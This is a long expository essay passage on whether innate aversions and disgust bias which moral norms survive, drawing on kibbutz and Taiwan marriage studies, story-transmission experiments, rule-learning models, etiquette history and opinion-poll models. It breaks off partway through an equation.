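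Evolutionary theory gives a good reason to expect an aversion to incest. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. People cannot perceive genes, but throughout history those who shared a childhood were usually siblings, so natural selection could have favored an aversion to sex with anyone they grew up with. If so, unrelated children who grow up together should also develop the aversion.

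Israeli kibbutzim seemed to offer such a case. Until the early 1980s, most of these communal villages raised children in same-age groups. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, describes groups of about fifteen unrelated children who ate and slept together and spent at most three hours a day with their parents and siblings. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group (about one in two hundred).

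*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) gives several reasons to doubt that this figure shows an aversion. Each child had only a few opposite-sex peers, and could later marry someone from another age group, another kibbutz or the army. John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that marriages within groups were about as common as expected given these alternatives. Several researchers also reported that kibbutzim discouraged romance within the group. Shepher thought that parents favoured marriages within it, but his only evidence was one parent's humorous remark. People can also be attracted to each other without marrying.

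The evidence from Taiwan is stronger. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared two kinds of arranged marriage there, using data on more than 14,000 marriages. In a "major" marriage, the couple first met on their wedding day. In a "minor" marriage, the husband's family had adopted the bride as a young girl and raised her with him. Major marriages produced 25% more children, and minor marriages had 2.5 times the divorce rate. The younger the bride was at adoption, the fewer children the couple had and the more likely they were to divorce. These tendencies were strongest among brides adopted before age three.

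Critics have suggested other reasons why minor marriages went badly. These marriages had low status and attracted ridicule, and families often treated the adopted girl worse than the son she was to marry. Dwight Read points out that the two grew up as brother and sister and learned only around the time of the marriage that they were not siblings. The incest taboo itself may therefore have put them off.

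The effect of age is harder to explain in these ways. Low status and ridicule should have harmed a marriage whether the bride arrived at age one or six, although an earlier adoption also meant more years of bad treatment and of thinking of the boy as a brother. Wolf also found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction when the husband was at least nine years older than the bride. This fits the idea that the aversion comes from sharing early childhood, since these boys were well past that stage when the girl arrived.

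Even so, couples in minor marriages had four-fifths as many children as couples in major ones. Shor and Simchai conclude that the data show reduced attraction at most and do not justify the word "aversion". They make the same criticism of Justine McCabe's study of a Lebanese village, where some men married cousins, often ones they had grown up with. Those marriages produced 23% fewer children than others and were four times as likely to end in divorce.

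Two later studies directly asked people from kibbutzim about their feelings. Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. A third reported strong attraction to at least one member of their group, and a fifth reported moderate attraction. Just under half reported indifference, and almost nobody reported aversion.

Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel drew the opposite conclusion from surveys of 49 people, published in 2012. Participants rated how appealing or disgusting they would find it to kiss or have sex with each of their opposite-sex peers, on a combined scale from −10 to 10. Men's ratings averaged −2.05 in one sample and −1.39 in the other, and the longer a man had lived with a peer, the less attractive he found her. But the longer a woman had lived with a male peer, the more appealing she found the idea of sex with him, which is the opposite of what Westermarck's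 hypothesis predicts.

Shor, who has a stake as one of the interviewers, argues that the two sets of findings are more compatible than they seem. A man who had desired one girl in his group and felt nothing for the others would count as attracted in the interviews, but could have a negative average in the survey. The interviews also covered adolescence, while the survey asked adults about their current feelings, and many of them may have been married. Both studies have weaknesses. Critics have suggested that interview participants may have exaggerated their feelings to please the researchers. Neither study compared feelings toward peers with feelings toward outsiders, so the survey's slightly negative average may be how most people feel about most of their acquaintances.

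Growing up together probably reduces attraction, and the best evidence is the effect of age in Taiwan. There is much less evidence that it produces the active disgust required by Westermarck's account of the taboo. In both kibbutz studies, people felt far worse about sex between siblings than about sex between peers, although they had spent more of their childhood with their peers. A shared childhood cannot explain that difference, but it could be explained by the incest taboo, which was as strong in kibbutzim as elsewhere.

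### The gap between the aversion and the taboo

Cofnas argues that the aversion, even if it is real and strong, cannot explain the taboo. One reason is that the aversion is towards childhood companions, but the taboo is on sex between siblings. A norm that simply expressed the aversion would forbid sex between unrelated people who had grown up together and permit it between siblings who had grown up apart. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised this difficulty in 1983 and called it the representation problem.

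Neven Sesardic replied that people may misinterpret their own feelings. A woman who feels no attraction to her brother looks for an explanation, and "he is my brother" comes to mind more easily than "I spent my early childhood with him". Cofnas objects that this assumes what needs explaining. In his view, "brother" and "sister" are such meaningful categories because norms already give siblings duties to each other and forbid them to marry. Before those norms existed, "childhood companion" might have seemed just as important. This objection is not decisive, because Cofnas himself grants that early humans could easily have recognised the bond between a mother and her offspring, and people who recognised that bond could easily have noticed which children had the same mother.

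The other difficulty is that the aversion is personal, whereas the taboo applies to everyone. Wolf, whose own data are the best evidence for the aversion, called this the moralization problem. Someone who has no desire to sleep with a sibling has no obvious reason to care whether other people sleep with theirs. Strong desires do not generally produce norms that support them either. Parents want to put their own children first, yet many societies, including all nomadic foragers according to Boehm, have norms against some kinds of favouritism towards relatives.

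Disgust might close this gap if people felt it on imagining other people's incest and condemned whatever disgusted them. But disgust alone seems to do little to make people judge an innocent act wrong. In an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, participants received a hypnotic suggestion to feel disgust when they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". They then read about a student representative who chose discussion topics that would appeal to both students and professors. On a scale from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 100, they rated his behaviour 14.0 on average when the description contained the word and 2.7 when it did not, so even the higher rating was near the bottom of the scale. Many acts, such as picking one's nose in private, also disgust people without seeming immoral.

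Lieberman and Lobel tested the connection in the case of incest. In one sample, people who had spent more time living with opposite-sex peers were no more likely to think it wrong for two members of a group to have sex or marry. In the other, participants ranked ten acts from most wrong (1) to least wrong (10). Those who had lived with opposite-sex peers for longer ranked sex between classmates as somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.34, and their own feelings of aversion accounted for the association. But any aversion they felt had not led participants to regard such sex as seriously wrong. Its average rank was 8.86, close to converting to another religion (9.00). They ranked speeding on the highway (6.66) as worse, and sex between a brother and sister (3.76) as much worse.

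An earlier study gives Westermarck more support. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, found that the longer people had lived with someone of the opposite sex in childhood, the more strongly they opposed sibling incest between other people. This held even when they were not genetically related to the person they had lived with, and their beliefs about relatedness made no difference once the researchers controlled for time spent together. Personal experience therefore seems to affect judgments about third parties. However, the study measured how strongly people hold the norm, which does not explain how societies came to have it.

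Shor and Simchai propose that people in small, close-knit groups that they cannot leave avoid sex with one another because it would threaten the group. Cofnas thinks this may help the taboo persist but cannot explain its origin, because the proposal has the same two problems: the motive applies to any close-knit group, related or not, and it gives nobody a reason to care what other families do.

He prefers the explanation that people noticed what inbreeding does to children. This avoids the representation problem, because the harm depends on kinship, and the moralization problem, because the birth of a disabled child could burden everyone in a small band. The anthropologist William Durham searched records of 60 cultures for beliefs about the consequences of incest. In 40 of them, people believed that it would lead to some kind of punishment, and in 20 of those 40 he also found the idea that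 it produces unhealthy offspring. In the late sixth century, Pope Gregory I defended the ban on marriage between first cousins by saying that their children do not thrive.

These beliefs may have arisen after the taboo, as justifications for it. Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who had sex once, used two forms of contraception, enjoyed it and kept it secret. Participants insisted that this was wrong even when none of their reasons applied. People in other cultures may have cited sickly children in the same way, just as people in 16 of Durham's cultures cited supernatural punishment. The harm may also be harder to notice than this explanation requires. Cofnas himself reports that, until the 1960s, nearly all Western scientists believed inbreeding was not dangerous.

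### Is it enough to raise the odds?

Dale does not answer the two objections in detail, but one could reply, based on his model, that a bias only has to make a norm more likely, and that it might do so even if its content differs from the norm's.

Most incest taboos apply to genetic relatives, and Dale and Cofnas draw opposite conclusions from this. Dale regards it as support for the bias and says he would find the case for it less convincing if a significant number of taboos covered unrelated people. Cofnas thinks it counts against the bias, because an aversion to childhood companions ought to produce taboos that cover them.

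Cofnas is right if people turn their aversions directly into rules. But if the aversion only affects which rules last, a rough match between the aversion and the rule is enough. Most siblings grow up together, so a ban on sex between siblings mainly forbids what few people want to do, and they have little reason to resist it. A ban on marrying cousins from distant villages lacks this advantage. The moralization problem also becomes less serious, because the general capacity for norms already leads people to apply rules to others. For example, people can scold a stranger for skating the wrong way round a rink without having any personal aversion to doing it.

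Applying the model with two norms to whole societies instead of children gives a rough estimate of how much such a limited effect could achieve. Suppose that in every generation, 1% of the societies without a sibling taboo adopt one for reasons unrelated to aversion, such as sickly infants, alliances with in-laws or a priest's dream. If societies with the taboo dropped it at the same rate, half of all societies would have it in the long run. If the aversion made the taboo so easy to live with that only 0.05% of societies dropped it per generation, about 95% would have it. Closing half the gap to that level would take about 66 generations, or more than 1,600 years, which is a short time in the history of the species. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows that a bias could make a norm nearly universal just by making societies less likely to drop it.

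This version of the hypothesis survives both objections, but it is weaker than Westermarck's because the aversion is no longer the source of the taboo. It also needs different evidence, namely that societies drop the sibling taboo less often than equally old taboos without a similar aversion behind them. None of the studies of kibbutzim or Taiwan measured this.

The known exceptions show that a morality that approves of incest is possible and can last a very long time. Royal families in Egypt, Hawaii and the Inca empire had marriages between brothers and sisters. Commoners in Roman Egypt did too, for at least two and a half centuries, apparently by preference. Zoroastrians practised marriage between siblings, and between parents and children, for about fifteen hundred years, or some sixty generations. However, Zoroastrian religious authorities strongly encouraged these marriages, so the case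 does not show whether the practice would have lasted without that encouragement.

According to Cofnas, many other traditional societies had no norm about sibling incest. That makes the taboo less universal than Dale supposes, but we can infer little from it about the aversion, because a society where hardly anyone wants to sleep with a sibling can do without a rule against it.

### Emotions without moral instincts

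The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that morality needs no innate moral content and is a by-product of general capacities, above all emotions and the ability to learn from others. To think an act wrong, a person must be disposed to feel bad both about doing it and about others doing it, even when the act does not affect her. Disgust alone is not enough for a moral judgment. Someone may be disgusted to see a friend accidentally cut a finger, but would not feel guilty about cutting her own. Parents punish a child, withdraw affection or point out a victim's distress until the child feels guilty about breaking a rule and angry at others who break it.

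This gives Prinz a simple answer to the moralization problem, since children learn to have feelings about other people's conduct as well as their own. The history of cousin marriage may also support him. From the fourth century, the Catholic Church banned cousin marriage, polygyny and adoption. These bans made people more likely to die without heirs, in which case the Church inherited their property. Cofnas mentions this self-interested motive, which Prinz and the anthropologist Jack Goody have described, as an alternative to Pope Gregory's explanation. Whatever the motive, many Westerners still consider sex between first cousins taboo long after their society forgot the reason for the ban. If a rule can acquire emotional force this way, strong feelings about a norm are poor evidence that the feelings came first.

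Prinz also points to the variety of moral codes, and holds that virtually no substantive moral norm is universal. Societies have permitted cannibalism, ritual scarring and violence against outsiders, as one would expect if culture determined what people feel strongly about. Dale answers that the variety has a pattern, with taboos everywhere clustering around sex, food and harm. But shared practical problems could produce the same pattern. Arnon and Yair Levy suggest that norms against harm could be a "good trick" that many societies discovered separately, like covering one's head in the sun. Dale replies that harming others often benefits the person who does it in the short term, so people would not reliably discover for themselves that they should refrain.

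Prinz and Dale disagree less than their labels suggest. Neither believes in innate moral rules or a special moral faculty, and both accept that people have emotions by nature. The limits of moral change depend on whether culture can attach those emotions to anything equally easily. If children could learn to be as disgusted by teal socks as by rotten meat or sex between siblings, with no more teaching, emotions would place no limit on morality. But the general emotions in Prinz's account already work as innate biases if some acts provoke disgust or anger with less teaching than others. Incest is a poor test case because nearly everyone researchers can ask has already learned the taboo. Experiments with unfamiliar rules and stories avoid this problem.

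## Experiments on which norms and stories people learn and pass on

If an idea's content affects whether it survives, people should remember and repeat some material more than other material that differs only in content. Most researchers have tested this with stories, because a story of a few sentences can pass through several people in one session.

A story may fail to spread because the next person doesn't want to hear it, forgets it, or decides not to repeat it. Eriksson and Coultas (2014), in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, call the corresponding phases of transmission choose-to-receive, encode-and-retrieve and choose-to-transmit. A bias may act in only one of these phases. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, cites an experiment in which participants who had to remember a story recalled information about social life better than information about survival, but participants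 did not favor social information when choosing what to read or pass on.

Norms go through these phases differently from gossip. A child can't choose whether to hear rules about table manners, and parents may repeat them out of duty even if they find them dull. For norms, a bias in memory therefore probably matters more than a bias in what people enjoy hearing.

### Disgust in urban legends

In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) studied urban legends, stories that people tell as true, usually about a friend of a friend. They suspected that legends spread partly by provoking emotions that most people share. They chose disgust as a hard case, because it is not obvious why anyone would want to spread it.

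In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends, including 76 that the researchers had picked for being disgusting. The students were more willing to repeat the more disgusting stories, once the analysis controlled for plausibility and other qualities. The effect was moderate, with a standardised coefficient of 0.27, compared with 0.49 for how interesting the story was. The students were no more willing to repeat legends that contained a moral lesson.

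In the second study, the researchers rewrote twelve legends at three levels of disgust and gave each of 42 students one level. In one legend, a man buys a soda with a dead rat in it. He smells the rat before drinking in the mildest version, drinks the liquid in the middle one, and swallows pieces of the rat in the strongest. Students rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to pass the story on. The strongest versions scored 0.71 points higher than the mildest, although students found them less plausible. The middle versions scored only 0.07 points higher than the mildest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

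The first two studies asked people what they would do, while the third looked at what people had done by counting how many of ten websites listed each of the 76 disgusting legends. Each additional type of disgusting element, such as contact with bodily fluids or eating something inedible, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. The people who ran the sites may have especially liked revolting stories, but they were at least collecting legends for their own reasons. Since every legend in the sample was somewhat disgusting, the result doesn't show that disgusting legends do better than other kinds.

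Eriksson and Coultas then tested memory as well as choice. They wrote more and less disgusting versions of stories based on urban legends and passed them along chains of participants. In one experiment people only read and recalled the stories, while in another they chose what to read and what to pass on. In both experiments, the more disgusting versions were more likely to survive further down the chain.

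Other strong emotions may aid recall as much as disgust does. In *Chicken Tumours and a Fishy Revenge*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn passed four legends along 40 chains of three people. Two of the legends provoked strong emotions. In one, a woman eats a chicken burger and learns that the mayonnaise was pus from a tumour. In the other, a dinner guest breaks wind through what he takes for a window but is the serving hatch. The other two legends, about steroids in chicken and rotting fish in an unfaithful boyfriend's car, provoked weaker emotions. People recalled the more emotional pair much more accurately, and it made no difference whether a legend was pleasant or unpleasant. Emotional strength alone accounted for about 42% of the variation in recall. But with only two legends at each level, other differences between the stories may explain some of that, such as the serving hatch making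 a good punchline.

Acerbi's experiments were much larger, and he registered his predictions in advance. He put 1,080 people in the UK into chains of three and gave them versions of short texts that differed in one detail. The disgust text described an outbreak of disease in a hospital. In one version the cause was contaminated faeces in the toilets, and in the other the disease spread when one person touched another. The version with faeces did not survive significantly better, but texts with a negative detail or a threat survived better than their neutral versions.

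Acerbi also asked another 1,200 people whether they would share the same texts online. The negative version again had an advantage, but the threatening version did not. When sharing was anonymous, the odds that someone would share the disgusting version were about 30% lower than for the neutral one. This failure to reproduce the disgust effect is not decisive, because he used only one disgust text. Both versions of it also described a risk of infection, so the neutral one may have been nearly as gripping.

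A study of two countries raises a bigger problem for the idea of an innate bias. In *Cross-cultural differences in emotional selection on transmission of information* (2016), Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra found that Americans favoured stories with rats and maggots, while Indians did not. In four further studies, Indian participants tended to be less interested than Americans in disgusting stories and news, and more interested in happy surprises and good news, such as the opening of a new public facility.

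People in India and the United States may still feel disgust by nature. Local manners could determine whether a disgusting story is worth telling, or rats may be too common in some places to mention. But a feeling can limit which norms and stories last in a culture only if it affects what people remember, repeat or obey. If disgust affects retelling differently in the two countries, the experiments with Americans have measured a bias that is at least partly learned. Most of the other experiments recruited adults in Western countries, many of them students, so they can't show which part of the bias would appear in every culture.

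### Stories about good and bad deeds

Disgusting legends are rather indirect evidence about morality. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) tested moral content directly in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*. They wrote pairs of short stories with the same outcome, which was deliberate in one version and accidental in the other. In one pair, a man finds that his bicycle has a flat tyre, either because somebody slashed it or because it picked up a thorn.

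Forty people, in ten chains of four, each read and retold ten of these stories. The moral versions survived no better overall than the accidental ones. But more of a story survived when a separate group of raters judged the behaviour in it to be more virtuous. Each extra point on the moral goodness scale multiplied the odds of recalling a given story element by about 2.2. Ratings of moral badness did not predict survival.

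A second study, with new stories and 36 people in chains of three, found a smaller effect in the same direction, multiplying the odds by about 1.5. This time, electrodes on participants' palms measured their physical arousal. More arousing stories seemed to survive slightly less well, but the estimate was −0.70 with a standard error of 0.66, so it could easily be chance. The paper's title therefore overstates the results, which give fair evidence that goodness helped stories survive but hardly any that arousal hurt.

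Even the evidence about goodness is hard to interpret. In both studies, participants retold disgusting stories more faithfully than stories about gratitude or elevation (the uplifting feeling of seeing someone behave well), the two emotions that good deeds tend to provoke. The advantage for goodness comes from statistical models that also account for each story's main emotion, and it is difficult to separate the effects of goodness and emotion with only eight or ten stories.

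If the effect is real, it seems to come from retelling rather than memory. In a supplementary study, Stubbersfield and colleagues found that people recalling the stories on their own did not remember the moral ones any better. Participants in the chains knew that a stranger would read what they wrote, and the researchers suggest that this led them to unconsciously favour virtuous material to make a good impression. This explanation fits the results of *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content*, in which American adults more often chose to pass on positive, calm stories.

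This kind of bias would not limit morality to a fixed range. People who want to impress strangers will tell stories about whatever those strangers admire, which might be generosity in one society and revenge in another. The bias would therefore strengthen the norms a society already has. In terms of the formal models, it would work like conformity, even though it looks like a preference for certain content in the laboratory.

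A story's content may still matter more than who tells it. In a review of research on content biases, Stubbersfield (2022) reports that a storyteller's prestige had less influence on which stories people passed on than social, threatening or emotionally negative content did. The source may matter more for norms, because a chief can punish people for breaking a rule but can't make them enjoy a story.

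### What a short chain can measure

Chains of three or four people are long enough to compare two versions of a story, but they provide little evidence of what would happen over generations. In the first study of good and bad deeds, the key moral detail survived to the end of 60% of the chains that began with it. If the detail was equally likely to be lost at each retelling, each person had about an 88% chance of keeping it, and after twenty people it would remain in about 8% of chains.

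Norms do not fade like this, partly because children hear them many times and from many people. The measurement is also a problem, because the researchers usually counted how many of the original story's elements each participant reproduced, not what people turned the lost elements into. In the model with two norms, the long-run result depends on switching in both directions, but counting losses measures only how often people abandon a norm, not how often they switch to it.

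An experiment by Bebbington and colleagues, which Stubbersfield and colleagues cite, comes closer to measuring an attractor. Chains of people retold a story that contained some ambiguous events, and these events were more likely to become negative than positive as the story was passed on. The participants changed the material in a consistent direction, as Sperber's theory predicts. A similar experiment with norms would start some chains with a ban on spitting at meals and others with permission to spit, and test whether both moved towards the same rule.

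Stories also lack the main feature of norms, which is that people must live by them. The most popular legend in Heath and colleagues' sample was about people who lick toads to get high. People can enjoy repeating it without licking toads or forbidding others to. Cofnas argued that unpopular norms fail because people refuse to live under them, and experiments on retelling stories can't test that.

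### Working out a rule from a scolding

Someone learning a norm has to work out what it covers. A school rule about litter, for example, may forbid only dropping litter, or it may also forbid leaving someone else's litter on the ground. A rule that forbids only producing an outcome is called act-based, and one that also forbids allowing the outcome is called consequence-based.

People tend to assume that rules are act-based. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants inferred that a rule was act-based from just one example of a person breaking it by intentionally causing the outcome. One possible explanation is an innate moral grammar, modeled on Chomsky's theory of language. Another is that emotions make people react more strongly to harmful acts than to harmful omissions.

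In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation that requires neither. They rely on the "size principle", which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If a child hears adults use an unfamiliar word for three dalmatians and nothing else, the word probably means "dalmatian". If it meant "dog", the child would probably have heard it used for a poodle or a terrier too. In general, when the evidence fits both a narrow hypothesis and a broad one, it favours the narrow one, because the broad one also predicted many things that did not happen.

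As an example with invented numbers, suppose that for every pupil who drops litter, three others walk past litter someone else dropped. If the school has the broad rule and teachers scold offenders at random, a quarter of scoldings will be for dropping litter. Under the narrow rule, all of them will be, so each scolding is four times as likely to be for dropping litter. The table shows how sure a new pupil should be that the rule is narrow, depending on what she expected beforehand.

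| Scoldings seen, all for dropping litter | Narrow rule 50% likely at first | Narrow rule 20% likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |

Even a pupil who starts out expecting the broad rule should change her mind after two or three scoldings. She can do this without any special moral instinct, just by noticing that nobody gets into trouble for walking past a crisp packet.

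The size principle alone does not guarantee that narrow rules win in the long run. Suppose each pupil sees one scolding, starts with no preference between the rules, and adopts each with its posterior probability. A pupil whose teacher holds the broad rule has a 25% chance of seeing a scolding for dropping litter, and then an 80% chance of adopting the narrow rule, so she has a 20% chance overall of adopting the narrow rule. A pupil whose teacher holds the narrow rule always sees a scolding for dropping litter, and has a 20% chance of adopting the broad rule. Because these rates are equal, the school ends up evenly split between the rules, matching the pupils' prior, as Griffiths and Kalish's theorem predicts.

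Two realistic changes would favour the narrow rule. If pupils always adopt the more probable rule, everyone taught by a holder of the narrow rule will adopt it, as will a quarter of the other pupils, so eventually the whole school will hold it. Alternatively, teachers who believe in the broad rule may scold only pupils who drop litter, because those pupils are easier to catch. If pupils still adopt rules in proportion to their probability and don't realise that the scoldings are selective, 80% of those teachers' pupils will adopt the narrow rule, and the share of the school holding it will settle at 80%. In either case, the narrow, act-based rule is an attractor although nobody has an innate bias towards it.

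### Expectations that come from other rules

People may also expect act-based rules because most of the rules they already know are act-based. Ayars and Nichols call this kind of expectation an "overhypothesis", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each can guess the colour of the next bag after seeing a single marble. Similarly, learning many rules can teach a person what to expect of a new one.

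Ayars and Nichols tested whether they could shift this expectation. In their first study, participants learned three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, and then had to work out a new rule from examples. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, three consequence-based rules had more influence than one. The third study used laws, some of which punished people even for accidents. Participants who had seen such laws were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents too.

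A learner could change her expectations quickly. Suppose a newcomer to a country thinks there is a 75% chance that nine in ten of its rules are act-based, and a 25% chance that nine in ten are consequence-based. Before learning any rules, she should think the first one is 70% likely to be act-based. If it turns out to be consequence-based, she should think the next one is 30% likely to be act-based. After three consequence-based rules in a row, that probability falls to about 10%.

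If people learn this way, the prior in the iterated learning model can change, and each reform can make the next one easier to learn. In a society that began to punish people for failing to rescue strangers, children might readily accept other duties to prevent harm. Children in two societies could each find their own society's kind of rule natural, even if neither kind were closer to human nature.

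Nichols extended the approach in *Rational rules* (2021), which uses general-purpose learning to explain why people expect new rules to be act-based. If he is right, human moral psychology needs fewer innate biases than nativists suppose. A very different kind of learner could also develop the same preference for act-based rules if it received similar evidence and drew similar inferences. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees that people acquire moral norms through general learning, but denies that this learning is Bayesian. She regards the performance of large language models as further evidence that moral thinking does not need its own faculty.

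However, the experiments don't rule out an innate bias. They show that evidence can change what people expect of a rule, but this would also be true if an innate expectation were flexible. Anyone old enough to take part had already learned many rules, so the experiments could not show where the expectation first came from. Infants who had encountered hardly any rules would be a better test, if researchers could find a way to measure what they expect.

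The explanation also assumes that most existing rules are act-based. That pattern could have come from scolding aimed at the offenders who are easiest to catch, or from an innate tendency to blame people more for what they do than for what they allow. In the formal models, even a slight tendency can have a large effect on the rules after many generations. Children who then learned from those rules would look like unbiased learners, because the bias would already be in their evidence.

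Statistical inference also requires a set of possible rules to compare. The new pupil considers whether the school forbids dropping litter or leaving it, but she doesn't consider a rule against dropping litter with the left hand on a Tuesday, although that rule would fit three scoldings on a Tuesday equally well and she should prefer it by the size principle. Something must already make some distinctions, such as the one between doing and allowing, seem relevant. It might be innate, or it might come from language and earlier experience.

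### Rules that a host cannot waive

Learning of this kind can explain why rules tend to have a certain form, but not what they are about. The size principle works equally well for rules about litter, spit or the colour teal. If people find some of these subjects easier to moralise than others, emotions are a more likely reason.

Nichols tested this in "Norms with feeling", his 2002 experiment on disgusting behaviour at the table. Psychologists had long known that people distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as playing with one's food. To study the distinction, psychologists typically ask people how serious an act is and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. A teacher can let a class play with their food, but most people think hitting a classmate would be wrong whatever the teacher said.

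Nichols proposed that the distinction between moral and conventional rules depends on both information about which acts are forbidden and an emotional response to some of those acts. If so, any rule that forbids something upsetting should seem more than conventional, even if breaking it harms nobody. Spitting at the table is a good test because it breaks a rule of etiquette and also disgusts people. As predicted, participants judged such acts differently from ordinary breaches of convention.

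The result fits well with Wheatley and Haidt's hypnosis experiment, in which disgust did little to make an innocent act seem wrong. The student representative in that story had broken no rule, whereas a person who spits at dinner has. Disgust may do little to create a norm but still change how people regard one they already hold. Nichols's theory of affective resonance depends on this second effect.

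The experiment can't show that the disgust came before the rule, since participants may have learned the disgust from the rule, as Prinz would expect. Fu argues that the empirical studies do not support Nichols's account, and that emotions are important to moral judgment but are not its foundation. Judging a rule to be more than conventional is also different from passing it on, and no participant had to teach the rule to anyone else.

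Still, the result suggests that disgust could make norms last for reasons unrelated to memory. If people think a rule about forks depends on the host, they can drop it when the host changes or the court adopts a new fashion. They have less reason to drop a rule against spitting if they think no host could make spitting acceptable.

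## Records of moral change in etiquette books and opinion polls

Experiments can show which rules people remember or take seriously, but researchers need historical records to find out which ones last for centuries. Nichols used old rules of etiquette, and a group at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm has used opinion polls. Their results seem to conflict. Disgust appears to have helped rules of etiquette survive, yet opinions that people defend on grounds of purity have been losing support for decades.

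### Which table manners survived

The rules that Nichols compared in *On the Genealogy of Norms* all date from the sixteenth century, so their age cannot explain why the ones against disgusting actions lasted better than the rest. But the comparison requires deciding whether each rule forbids something disgusting and whether it is still in force, and both can be hard to judge. According to Wouters, in *Manners*, the Dutch humanist Erasmus advised his readers to spit under the table instead of on or over it. Later manners increasingly restricted spitting and eventually banned it. Erasmus's rule could be counted as having survived, since people still may not spit over the table, or as having disappeared, since they may no longer spit under it. In the two-norm model, norm A replaced norm B. That is closer to attraction than to survival, because the rule changed in the direction that disgust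 would favour.

Modern etiquette books are an unreliable guide to which rules people still follow. Most don't forbid blowing one's nose into the tablecloth, for example, because most readers already know not to. In a passage that Ellopos reproduces, Steven Pinker suggests that people work out most such rules from a few principles, such as considering the sensibilities of others. *The Decline in Collective Conscience as Found in Shifting Norms and Values* (2014) compares three editions of Emily Post's *Etiquette* to find out whether American rules have become more general in this way. If they have, a specific rule could disappear from the books even though people still follow it.

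The judgment about disgust has a worse problem, because people today grew up with the surviving rules and may have learned their disgust from them. They would then classify these rules as rules against disgusting acts, even if disgust had never helped any rule to last. Medieval people blew their noses with their fingers. As late as 1885, a German manners book told readers to use only a handkerchief and, as Wouters reports, conceded that decent behaviour took "courage and mastery over oneself". Much of the disgust people now feel when someone blows their nose with their fingers may therefore have come from the rule. It would be safer to classify rules by substance, such as spit, mucus or excrement, before checking which ones survived.

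Concern for health could also have preserved the rules against disgusting acts. The sociologist Norbert Elias, who traced modern manners to the courts of Renaissance Europe, noticed that etiquette books rarely mention health, and nobody understood microbes until well into the nineteenth century. Knowledge of infection therefore cannot explain why the rules lasted through the first three hundred years. It could explain why they lasted after that, since most British buses still had "No Spitting" signs in the 1960s. If these rules had already outlasted the others by 1850, hygiene would be a much weaker alternative explanation.

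Class is harder to rule out. Arditi, in *A Genealogy of Manners*, uses courtesy manuals from the thirteenth to the eighteenth century to study how manners relate to power, and *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* notes that manners can mark people off by class or caste even when disgust underpins them. A rule about how low to bow to a duke loses its purpose when dukes lose their power. If many of the other sixteenth-century rules also marked rank, they would have died out anyway, and the rules against disgusting acts would look durable by comparison. It would be fairer to compare the rules against disgusting acts with rules that neither mark rank nor involve disgust, such as a rule against interrupting.

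Another explanation also relies on emotion but does not require strict norms to be easier to remember. In *Asymmetries in punishment propensity may drive the civilizing process*, Strimling, Eriksson and de Barra (2018) note that norms about bodily fluids and violence have become stricter in many societies, and attribute this to a difference in who punishes whom. Institute for Futures Studies' *The road to civilization goes through threat and punishment* gives the example of sneezing into one's hand. People with strict views feel threatened by it and frown, whereas easygoing people have no reason to frown at someone who uses a tissue. Social pressure therefore mostly favors the strict norm, which can spread even if both norms are equally easy to remember. Plakias (2018) similarly proposes that disgust works as a signal that stops others from imitating a violation.

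Either mechanism would produce Nichols's result, and either would still make disgust or a sense of threat a bias in favour of certain norms. None of this shows that the trend towards stricter cleanliness is permanent, since Europeans once had high standards of cleanliness and lost them. First Things' *History of Disgust* reports Martha Nussbaum's objection that Elias looked at too short a period, because Roman sanitary practices were in many respects ahead of Britain's until very recently.

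### Arguments that work on everybody

Opinion polls cover decades instead of centuries, but they measure how many people held each view. The Stockholm group uses them to test moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015 to explain why public opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal.

The theory borrows from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds. Psychologists call harm, fairness and liberty "individualizing" concerns because they are about what happens to individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" concerns because they are about holding a group together. In surveys, conservatives treat both sets as relevant to right and wrong, while liberals mostly recognise only the individualizing ones. Arguments from fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, while arguments from purity mainly persuade conservatives.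 Strimling calls this a "built-in moral tilt" in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*.

On most issues, one opinion has better individualizing arguments than its opposite. In the theory, this is the opinion's argument advantage. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) models how opinions then change. At each step, some people hear an argument from someone they disagree with. Conservatives are equally likely to be persuaded in either direction. Liberals are more likely to adopt the advantaged opinion than to give it up.

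Take a town of 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, with both groups evenly split on some issue. Suppose 4% of people hear an argument at each step that would change their minds if it supported the opposite opinion and appealed to them. Half of those arguments support the opposite opinion. Among the conservatives, ten people switch to the advantaged opinion and ten switch away from it. Among the liberals, ten switch to it, but only five switch away if the advantage is 0.5. The liberals have moved by half a percentage point and the conservatives not at all. But at the next step, conservatives hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often, so they begin to move towards it too.

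In symbols, let *L*, *C* and *M* be the shares who hold the advantaged opinion among liberals, among conservatives and in the whole population. Let *q* be the share of people who are liberals, *h* the size of the argument advantage, and *k* the 4% in the example. The model's equations then simplify to:

change in *C* = *k*(*M* − *C*)

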